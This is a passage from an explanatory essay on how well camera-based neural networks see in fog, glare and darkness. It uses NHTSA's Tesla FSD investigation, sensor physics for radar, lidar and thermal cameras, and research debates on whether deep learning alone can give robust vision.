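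Tesla was due to answer the July letter by 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September. The investigation was still open then. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that an engineering analysis is required before NHTSA can seek a recall, though it does not always lead to one. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA typically finishes such an analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027.

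The case is good evidence that a neural-network system in millions of cars can fail to recognise common conditions that impair its cameras, but much weaker evidence about the limits of deep learning. Fog or glare may have removed the vehicle ahead from the image, the network may have been trained on too few such images, or it may have used the wrong cues. The published summaries do not distinguish between these causes. They also do not compare FSD with human drivers on the same roads or give a crash rate, which would require the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility.

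The recordings NHTSA has requested could help. If people can see the vehicle ahead in the camera's original footage in time to brake, the software failed to use information the camera captured. If they cannot, engineers could still retrain a network on similar scenes and test whether it finds the vehicle in the crash footage.

### Tesla's reasons for using only cameras

Tesla (2025) describes its approach to autonomy as "a camera-only architecture with neural networks". One reason is cost. In April 2025, Musk told investors that a Tesla probably cost between a fifth and a quarter as much as a car from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, which had chosen what he called an expensive set of sensors (transcript in Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*).

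Musk has also argued that radar makes the system worse. He wrote to a journalist that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). He accepted that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed. The journalist replied that it did, and Musk did not address this. Electrek also reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of removing radar, because rain or sun could blind the cameras.

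During the earlier investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA thinks it is relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for the tests and messages behind it. Electrek infers that it shows radar detecting things that cameras miss, but the document is not public and its title alone is poor evidence.

When an analyst asked about glare, fog and dust on the April 2025 call, Musk said glare does not blind Tesla's cameras because the software uses a "direct photon count", which bypasses the image signal processor that washes out the picture and adds noise. He said, without giving measurements, that the car can therefore drive almost straight at the sun and see in what looks like complete darkness, and that it probably sees slightly better in fog than the average person.

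Raw sensor readings could plausibly help a network, because they still contain differences between very bright pixels that an image signal processor can discard. But they cannot restore what the sensor failed to record, for example where sunlight has saturated its pixels.

Stray light inside the lens is harmful even below that maximum. Suppose a pixel showing a car collects 2,000 photons and one showing the road collects 1,600. The difference of 400 is about nine times the photon noise. If glare adds 50,000 photons to both pixels, the difference is still 400, but the noise rises to about 228, so the difference is only about 1.8 times the noise. Software can subtract the average glare but not its random variation. Combining many pixels would help, so a large car might remain detectable when a thin pole does not.

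NHTSA has asked Tesla how much photon counting reduces the effect of glare, which cars have it, and whether it would have helped in each crash. The answers on testing and deployment are among those it postponed to September.

### What radar, lidar and thermal cameras measure

Fog affects an ordinary camera by scattering light out of its path and adding grey light from other directions. If *V* is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, the share that remains at a distance *d* is

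contrast remaining = 0.05^(*d*/*V*)

For *V* = 100 metres, a car keeps 22% of its contrast at 50 metres, 5% at 100 metres and 0.25% at 200 metres. A car that differs from the road by 100 grey levels in clear air would differ by only a quarter of a level at 200 metres, which is less than the rounding step of an 8-bit image.

Lidar sends out short laser pulses and measures how long their reflections take to return, which is about 0.67 microseconds for an object 100 metres away. It measures distance directly and, because it supplies its own light, works in complete darkness. However, its light crosses the fog twice. Fog scatters the near-infrared light of most lidars about as strongly as visible light, so the share of the signal that survives is roughly 0.05^(2*d*/*V*), or 5% at 50 metres and 0.25% at 100 metres in the same fog. Droplets and dust also reflect some of the pulse back, which can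 look like an object close to the car. Timing helps to separate these early reflections from later ones, but an ordinary camera does not record it.

Radar does the same with radio waves. Car radars commonly work at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. Fog droplets are at most a few hundredths of a millimetre across, so they barely scatter these waves, although heavy rain weakens the signal more. Sunlight and darkness don't affect radar. Radar also measures relative speed from the reflection's change in frequency, which is about 15 kilohertz for a car approaching at 30 metres per second.

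Radar's long wavelength makes its picture coarse. The formula for the resolution of a lens, 1.22 λ/*D*, gives 2.7 degrees for an antenna 10 centimetres wide. At a distance of 100 metres, that angle spans almost 5 metres, more than the width of a lane. A stopped car can be hard to distinguish from a bridge or a sign, so software must either brake for harmless objects or risk ignoring real obstacles. Musk's objection is partly valid for radars like this. Radars with larger or more elaborate antennas separate objects better, but no radar can detect a painted line or the colour of a traffic light.

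Thermal cameras detect the infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature, usually at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. They need no light and headlights hardly affect them, so a pedestrian on a dark road stands out on a cool night. On a hot day, skin and clothing may be almost as warm as the road, and the contrast disappears. Thermal cameras have a longer range than ordinary ones in haze and some thin fogs, but lose most of this advantage when the droplets are larger than the wavelength. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so the cameras have to sit outside the windscreen.

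| Sensor | Darkness | Sun glare | Dense fog | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Noisy | May lose part of the scene | Loses contrast | Measures distance only indirectly |
| Lidar | Works | Some loss of range | Loses range, false reflections | Dark surfaces reflect little |
| Radar | Works | Works | Works | Coarse picture, no colour or markings |
| Thermal camera | Works | Mostly works | Loses contrast | Objects as warm as their surroundings |

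### Combining sensors whose quality changes

An extra sensor cannot raise the Bayes error, because the best possible system could always ignore it. But a real system may combine the measurements badly. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to a car with a typical error of 2 metres, a radar does so with a typical error of 4 metres, and the errors are independent. The best combination weights each estimate in proportion to 1/error², so the camera gets 80% of the weight and the radar 20%. In fog, the camera's error might rise to 20 metres while the radar's stays the same.

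| Method | Typical error in clear air | Typical error in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2.0 m | 20.0 m |
| Radar alone | 4.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Simple average | 2.2 m | 10.2 m |
| Fixed weights, 80% and 20% | 1.8 m | 16.0 m |
| Weights matched to the conditions | 1.8 m | 3.9 m |

In clear air, the simple average is worse than the camera alone, so Musk is right that adding radar can harm a system. With suitable weights, radar helps a little in clear air and a great deal in fog. But to choose those weights, the software must still detect when the camera has become unreliable.

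Comparisons on the same scenes support this approach. Mario Bijelic and colleagues (2020) drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with cameras, lidar and radar, and collected scenes in fog, snow and rain. They trained a network on clear-weather data to combine the sensors, giving more weight to those whose measurements varied more across the scene and so probably contained more information. It detected vehicles in bad weather better than single-sensor networks did. Its training data included no bad weather, so the gain came from the additional measurements and how it weighted them. By the definition used here, this is incremental engineering, since the system still learns from labelled examples and processes each scene in one pass.

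Radar might well have helped in the crashes where FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead, because vehicles reflect radio waves strongly. It would probably have helped less with a pedestrian, who reflects them weakly. Running the same scenes with and without radar data would test this, but the Teslas that no longer use radar recorded no radar data.

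## The arguments over whether vision needs more than deep learning

Radar and lidar supply measurements that a camera misses, but software still has to interpret them. Some researchers doubt that networks trained on examples can do this reliably in unfamiliar conditions. Four arguments support this doubt, and one from the history of AI opposes it.

### Vision as an inverse problem

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat grid of numbers, and a vision system has to work backwards from the numbers to the scene. Many different scenes can produce the same numbers. White paper that reflects 80% of 125 units of light gives a pixel the same value as grey card that reflects 20% of 500 units. A car 1.8 metres wide and 30 metres away appears as wide in the image as a toy car 6 centimetres wide and 1 metre away. Degradation such as blur or noise increases the number of possible scenes by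 hiding details that would rule some of them out.

The argument from this ambiguity has three premises:

1. Many scenes could have produced any given image.
2. Choosing the right one takes knowledge of which objects exist and how they cause images.
3. Training a network to match images with labels does not provide this knowledge.

*Conclusion:* such a network cannot interpret images reliably, least of all degraded ones.

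The dispute is mainly about whether training provides the knowledge that vision needs. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, accept that networks can learn part of this knowledge from large datasets, but they think handling the full variety of images requires causal models of the three-dimensional world. They compare Newton's laws, which have very few adjustable parameters, with Ptolemy's model of the solar system, which predicted the planets' positions very accurately but needed a lot of data to determine its details.

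Defenders of deep learning reply that a recogniser can use such knowledge without storing it as a model of the scene. By Bayes' theorem, a scene is probable given an image if the scene is common and would readily produce that image. A recogniser needs only the probability of each label, which is the sum of the probabilities of all scenes with that label. Training on labelled images estimates this sum directly. Suppose that 80% of the blurred upright shapes on pavements in the training images are pedestrians, compared with 5% of those in fields. A network that learns these frequencies has learned something about where people walk, even though it contains no explicit model of a street.

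This kind of knowledge can fail in unusual scenes. Yuille and Liu show a photograph of a monkey in the jungle with a guitar digitally added. A network identified the monkey as a person and the guitar as a bird, presumably because people carry guitars more often than monkeys do and jungles contain more birds than guitars.

A network can also score well without learning the rule its trainers intended. In one experiment in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, a ResNet-50 learned to tell drawings with a closed outline from drawings with only open ones. It classified 99.95% of new drawings of the same kind correctly, while people managed 88.4%. When the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, whereas people scored 90.5% with white lines instead of black. Another network, which could use only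 patches of 33×33 pixels, scored close to 90% on the original task, largely by detecting the ends of short lines. The ResNet-50 was trained on one narrow set of drawings, so more varied ones might have taught it a better rule.

In *Why vision is not both hierarchical and feedforward*, Herzog and Clarke (2014) make a related argument against classical models in which local filters pass their results forward from stage to stage, so that information lost early never returns. In their experiments, how well people saw one element depended on all the other elements in view and how these formed groups. This is evidence against those models of human vision, but it does not rule out every feed-forward network. A vision transformer, for example, can relate distant parts of an image in its first layer.

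*Five Points to Check* also describes a case of researchers concluding too quickly that a task needs feedback. Networks of up to six layers had failed to learn to judge whether two shapes in a picture were the same, even with a million training images. A feed-forward ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached high accuracy with 28,000 images. With only 1,000, it did worse on same-different tasks than on tasks about position, but people have a lifetime of practice at both.

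### The combinatorial argument

Yuille and Liu's main argument is about numbers. They describe a graphics program that draws a single object using 13 settings, such as the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. If each setting has 1,000 possible values, the program can draw 1,000¹³, or 10³⁹, different images. They reason as follows:

1. Objects, viewpoints, lighting, backgrounds and obstructions combine in exponentially many ways.
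2. Any dataset can contain only a tiny fraction of the combinations.
3. Deep networks interpolate between the images they have learned from but cannot extrapolate far beyond them.

*Conclusion:* deep networks "in their current forms" are very unlikely to cope with the full variety of real images.

Degradations further increase the number of possible images, because each of these images could also be dark, blurred or compressed. Yuille and Liu still expect deep networks to do very well on medical scans, where the surroundings vary little, and to be part of any eventual solution.

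The number of possible images does not by itself determine how many a learner needs. Yuille and Liu estimate that a person sees about a billion images a year, which is also a negligible share of the 10³⁹ possible images. If a learner can treat the 13 settings separately, it has only 13,000 values to learn. Learning how every two settings interact would involve 78 million pairs of values, and learning how every three interact would involve 286 billion triples. Each image contains 286 triples, so four billion well-varied images, about as many as ViT-22B learned from, would contain more than a trillion.

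Real datasets are less varied. Yuille and Liu point out that datasets for self-driving cars almost never contain a baby sitting in the road. They also cite a detector whose average precision for the same sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint. How well networks handle cases missing from their training data therefore depends largely on whether they can combine things they have learned separately.

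Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, tested whether networks trained on images with at most one alteration could recognise images with several. The six alterations were low contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn and a swirl. The test images had 160 combinations, with 40 of three alterations and 30 each of two, four, five and six. The researchers repeated the test with handwritten characters, small photographs of objects, and faces.

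Networks trained in the ordinary way scored far above chance on pairs of alterations and fairly well on triples, although they had never seen alterations combined. With five or six alterations, they rarely scored above chance. Training them to represent differently altered copies of a picture in the same way helped only slightly.

Missing information does not explain all of these failures. Inverting a picture's colours and rotating it a quarter turn removes no information, yet neither training method matched its accuracy on unaltered images for any pair of alterations. Longer combinations that include blur, noise and low contrast may well remove too much information. But chains of small networks, each trained to undo one alteration, often did better on these combinations than the ordinary network did, so at least some information remained.

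Mason and colleagues also built a modular network, with a separate group of layers to undo each alteration's effect on the network's internal representation. When an image had several alterations, the software inserted the relevant groups one after another. This network had the best average accuracy in almost every comparison, which supports Yuille and Liu's view that a system should represent the separate causes of an image. However, somebody had to tell the software which alterations each image contained, and the results varied considerably between training runs.

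A much larger model did not collapse under three corruptions at once. *CLEAR* (2026) builds on Bagel, a model that can both interpret and produce images, and trains it to generate an intermediate image before answering a question about a degraded picture. The training pictures had one corruption each, while the test pictures had three, drawn at random from 16 types and applied at medium strength. Over six sets of questions, Bagel averaged 63.2 and CLEAR averaged 65.8. CLEAR gained more than four points on three of the sets but lost 2.2 on RealWorldQA, a set of practical questions about everyday photographs.

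These results do not contradict those of Mason and colleagues. *CLEAR* used test pictures with fewer and milder corruptions, to keep the questions answerable. A large model's training data may also have included web photographs with combined degradations. The test therefore shows that training on single corruptions can help with combinations, but it does not rule out earlier training on similar images.

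Corruptions also interact in ways that depend on the model. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) examines models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. For OpenVLA, one of these models, correcting only the lighting reduced the estimated risk of failure by 0.04, correcting only the camera angle reduced it by 0.19, and correcting both reduced it by 0.86. Either problem was enough to cause failure, so repairing one achieved little. Engineers who repair one degradation at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of the repairs works. Another model, π0.5, was sensitive mainly to blur, and its corruptions mostly had separate effects that added up.

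### Recognising minimal images

If people recognise objects by working out how the visible parts fit together, they should be able to recognise them from very small fragments, and should fail abruptly when an essential part disappears. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest images people can recognise. They started with a photograph and made five slightly reduced versions, four by cropping and one by lowering the resolution. They repeated this with every version that people could still recognise. An image counted as minimal if at least half of its viewers recognised it but fewer than half recognised any of its five reduced versions.

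More than 15,000 people took part, each seeing only a few images so that nobody could learn the answers from a larger version. In *Minimal Images Class*, Ullman gives examples of how suddenly recognition fails. In one, 93% of people recognised the minimal image and 3% recognised the reduced version. In two others, the rate fell from 88% to 14% and from 88% to 16%. Each class of object had an average of 16.9 minimal images, which individually contained nothing superfluous but overlapped heavily. This redundancy may help people recognise objects in poor conditions, because fog or an obstacle that hides one sufficient fragment may leave another visible.

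People could also name and locate parts inside the minimal images, according to *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017). Comparing a minimal image with its reduced version often revealed which part, or which relation between parts, had disappeared. The argument for a different kind of method is then:

1. People recognise minimal images by interpreting their parts, so they fail abruptly when a part disappears.
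2. Computer programs recognise these images poorly, and their accuracy declines only gradually.

*Conclusion:* the programs lack a process that people rely on, and that would help with any image containing little information.

People's abrupt failure was weak evidence, because the cropping had stopped where they failed. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks also have fragile crops, which differ from people's in size and position. A small change to one of these crops can greatly alter a network's confidence, while people recognise both versions about equally often.

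*Five Points to Check* followed the original search procedure more closely but let a network, BagNet-33, choose the crops. BagNet-33 adds up evidence from small patches and ignores how they fit together. Its confidence in the right answer fell by an average of 0.99 at the last reduction, so an abrupt failure does not require interpreting parts.

This does not explain why the programs recognised people's minimal images poorly, or affect the finding that people can name the parts. But the programs date from 2016 or earlier, so their failures are poor evidence about current models.

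More recently, *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026) tested people and a model on 36 short video clips of kitchen tasks, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing them. The researchers repeatedly cropped each clip towards its corners, up to seven times, until fewer than half of the viewers recognised the action. They compared 4,360 people, who typed what they saw, with Side4Video, a video model that uses a CLIP-style image encoder and had been trained on 67,179 kitchen clips.

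The table shows how much recognition fell at the last reduction for five of the 14 actions. The figures are percentage points of accuracy for people and points of confidence in the right action for the model.

| Action | People | Side4Video |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 42.9 | −2.3 |
| Serve | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| Open | 38.1 | 5.4 |
| Take | 39.0 | 15.1 |
| Turn on | 31.1 | 19.4 |

The negative figure means the model became slightly more confident after losing part of the picture. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues found that people relied on the hands and the object they were handling, while the model often relied on the surroundings. They also divided each minimal clip into five pieces and played the pieces in a different order. For 345 of the 474 clips, fewer than half of the viewers then recognised the action, whereas the model was often insensitive to the change.

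People's failures again determined the crops, so the method partly explains the larger drop in human performance. The comparison between confidence and accuracy is also imperfect. The evidence about which parts of the picture matter is stronger, and it suggests that a model that recognises washing up by the sink may do well in a blurred kitchen but fail when the same action takes place elsewhere. Side4Video dates from 2023 and used a fairly small encoder, so a large vision-language model might behave differently.

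### Whether reliable vision has to resemble human vision

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticise the claim that deep networks are the best available models of how people see. They argue that a network may predict brain activity or human answers on a standard set of images while using different features from those people use. They recommend experiments that change one feature at a time, and report that networks reproduce few of the findings from such experiments in psychology.

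*Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (2022) compared people with networks on photographs whose pixels had been heavily rearranged. People based their answers on the boundaries and contours of objects, while networks relied more on colour and texture.

To turn this criticism into an argument about robustness, one has to add a premise:

1. Networks make different mistakes from people and use different features.
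2. Reliable vision in poor conditions requires the features or processes that people use.

*Conclusion:* current networks cannot become reliable in poor conditions.

Bowers and colleagues' criticism supports only the first premise, and results on distorted images count against the second. Li and colleagues describe a "paradigm shift" on LAION-C, in which the best classifiers match or outperform the best people, though their errors still have little in common with people's. In 2018, Yuille and Liu had written that people did much better than AI on almost all visual tasks. *Five Points to Check* adds that the same reasoning could be applied to people, who do badly on crops chosen by a network, yet nobody would conclude that people lack a process essential for recognition.

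It can even be useful for a network to make different mistakes from a person. Suppose that each misjudges 10% of a set of images. Both will be wrong on 10% if they make the same mistakes, on 4.6% if their error consistency is 0.4, and on only 1% if their errors are unrelated. A hospital that sends every disagreement to a second doctor would therefore catch more errors if the network and the first doctor made different mistakes.

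People find unfamiliar mistakes hard to anticipate. A driver supervising a car's driving software may relax when the road looks clear, which is dangerous if the software fails in conditions the driver considers easy. Software that made human-like errors would be easier to supervise, but not necessarily more accurate.

When images are degraded, it matters more whether a feature survives the degradation than whether people use it. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues warn that strong benchmark scores can hide a fundamental mismatch between how systems and people reach their answers. Li and colleagues' results are compatible with this warning because they concern how often the answers are right.

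### The argument from scale

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later limits progress. General methods that can use more computing power, mainly search and learning, then overtake these programs. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, where deep networks replaced programs that searched for edges or simple solid shapes.

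1. General methods improve as computing power grows, whereas hand-built knowledge soon reaches a limit.
2. Computing power continues to become cheaper.

*Conclusion:* researchers should expect more from larger-scale learning than from building in their ideas of how vision works.

Yuille and Liu recount that in the main object-detection contest, deep networks overtook programs that described each object as a set of movable parts. They also describe a workshop in August 2011 where vision researchers disagreed strongly about whether deep networks had much potential. A few years later, nearly everyone was using them, as the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun had predicted.

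On degraded images, learned methods have also generally beaten hand-designed ones. In *Dirty Pixels*, jointly trained processing beat conventional denoisers, and ViT-22B was far more accurate on ImageNet-C than any ResNet-50 with specially designed training edits. A simple tone-mapping step did help networks that worked from raw sensor data, but it helped larger networks less, as Sutton would expect.

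Existing results do not show that increasing model size is enough to make vision robust. Of the five encoders compared in *DINOv3*, the largest had the worst score on corrupted images. CLIP's robustness depended mainly on which images it was trained on. Li and colleagues found that classifiers with similarly high scores on ImageNet-C differed widely on LAION-C, so progress on familiar degradations does not carry over equally to new ones.

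Larger models may also improve mainly on pictures that people find easy. MIT News' *Image recognition accuracy* describes a 2023 project that measured how long people need to see a picture to recognise the object in it. In more than 200,000 trials, people saw a picture for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, then chose from 50 possible answers. Standard test sets consisted mostly of pictures that people recognised quickly. Larger models did considerably better on these pictures but improved less on the difficult ones, which people needed longer to recognise. The project used ordinary photographs, so the difficult pictures were not necessarily degraded.

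Lu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Sutton's, writing that robust vision depends on "how a model learns, not merely how much it learns". Their evidence includes the pictures in which parts of a scene form a larger, hidden shape. The network with the strongest infant-like training named the background scene in 20% of these pictures, against about 60% for other models, and named the hidden shape more often than much larger models did. However, these were special test pictures, and the comparison does not include the large models of late 2026.

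Recent open models still have trouble with basic perception. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 of them on degraded videos of driving and daily life. Under 11 of 12 corruptions, average accuracy fell most on the questions that required the least reasoning. Glass occlusion, for example, lowered accuracy by 27.1 points on the most basic questions and by 14.0 on the most demanding ones. This may be partly because the models had fewer right answers to lose on the harder questions. Even so, a loss of 27 points on basic questions suggests that better reasoning alone would not solve the problem.

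Sutton argues against building in knowledge, not against new methods. A network with feedback would be a conceptual advance, but it would also be the kind of general method he recommends, because it could learn everything from data and improve whenever it had time for more rounds of feedback.

### When a new idea counts as engineering

Both sides can interpret almost any success in their favor. Yuille and Liu's doubts concern deep networks as they were in 2018. If a vision transformer trained on captions later succeeds, a critic can say that deep networks have changed form, while a supporter can say that it is still deep learning. Mason and colleagues' modular network is similarly ambiguous, because it represents each cause of degradation separately, as critics recommend, but its modules are ordinary layers trained in the ordinary way.

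A method also starts to look like routine engineering once everyone uses it. Convolutional networks resemble early models of the visual cortex, and applying the same learned filters everywhere in an image was once a new idea about how to compute. They are now the standard example of an unmodified system. According to Yuille and Liu, researchers had developed almost all the basic ideas behind current networks by the 1990s, but recognized their strengths only once large datasets and fast computers became available. By the definition used here, AlexNet's success in 2012 was therefore mostly incremental engineering, although it transformed the field.

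The definition classifies an advance by what it changes, regardless of how much it improves performance. CLEAR can reasonably be called a conceptual advance because it changes the computation by having the model generate an image on the way to its answer, though it gained less than three points on combined corruptions. Training on larger and more varied datasets is incremental by the same definition, but has produced much larger gains.

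Researchers can avoid some of this argument by classifying a method before they know how well it works. If an ordinary network with equal training data and computation then matches the method's performance, the new idea was not necessary for the result, even if the method achieved it first.

### What each view predicts

The two views predict different results in experiments such as these:

| Experiment | If better training is enough | If vision needs a different computation |
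|---|---|---|
| Train on single corruptions and test on combinations of five or six | Ordinary networks improve as they grow and learn more kinds of corruption | Ordinary networks stay near chance, while networks that separate the causes improve |
| Ask large models to name the objects and parts in people's minimal images | They do about as well as people | They miss many objects, or name them without finding the parts |
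| Compare ordinary and feedback networks with equal data and computation on new degradations | Any difference shrinks as both networks grow | The feedback network keeps its lead |
| Repeatedly retrain a system on the failures it meets in use | New kinds of failure become rare | New kinds of failure keep appearing at a similar rate |

Mason and colleagues' experiment is the closest to the first of these, and its results fit the right-hand column. But the networks were small by current standards and learned from only six alterations, so it does not show what happens with larger networks trained on more alterations. A repeat would also need another network trained on the combinations themselves. If that network failed too, the images might no longer contain enough information, and the test could not distinguish between the two views.
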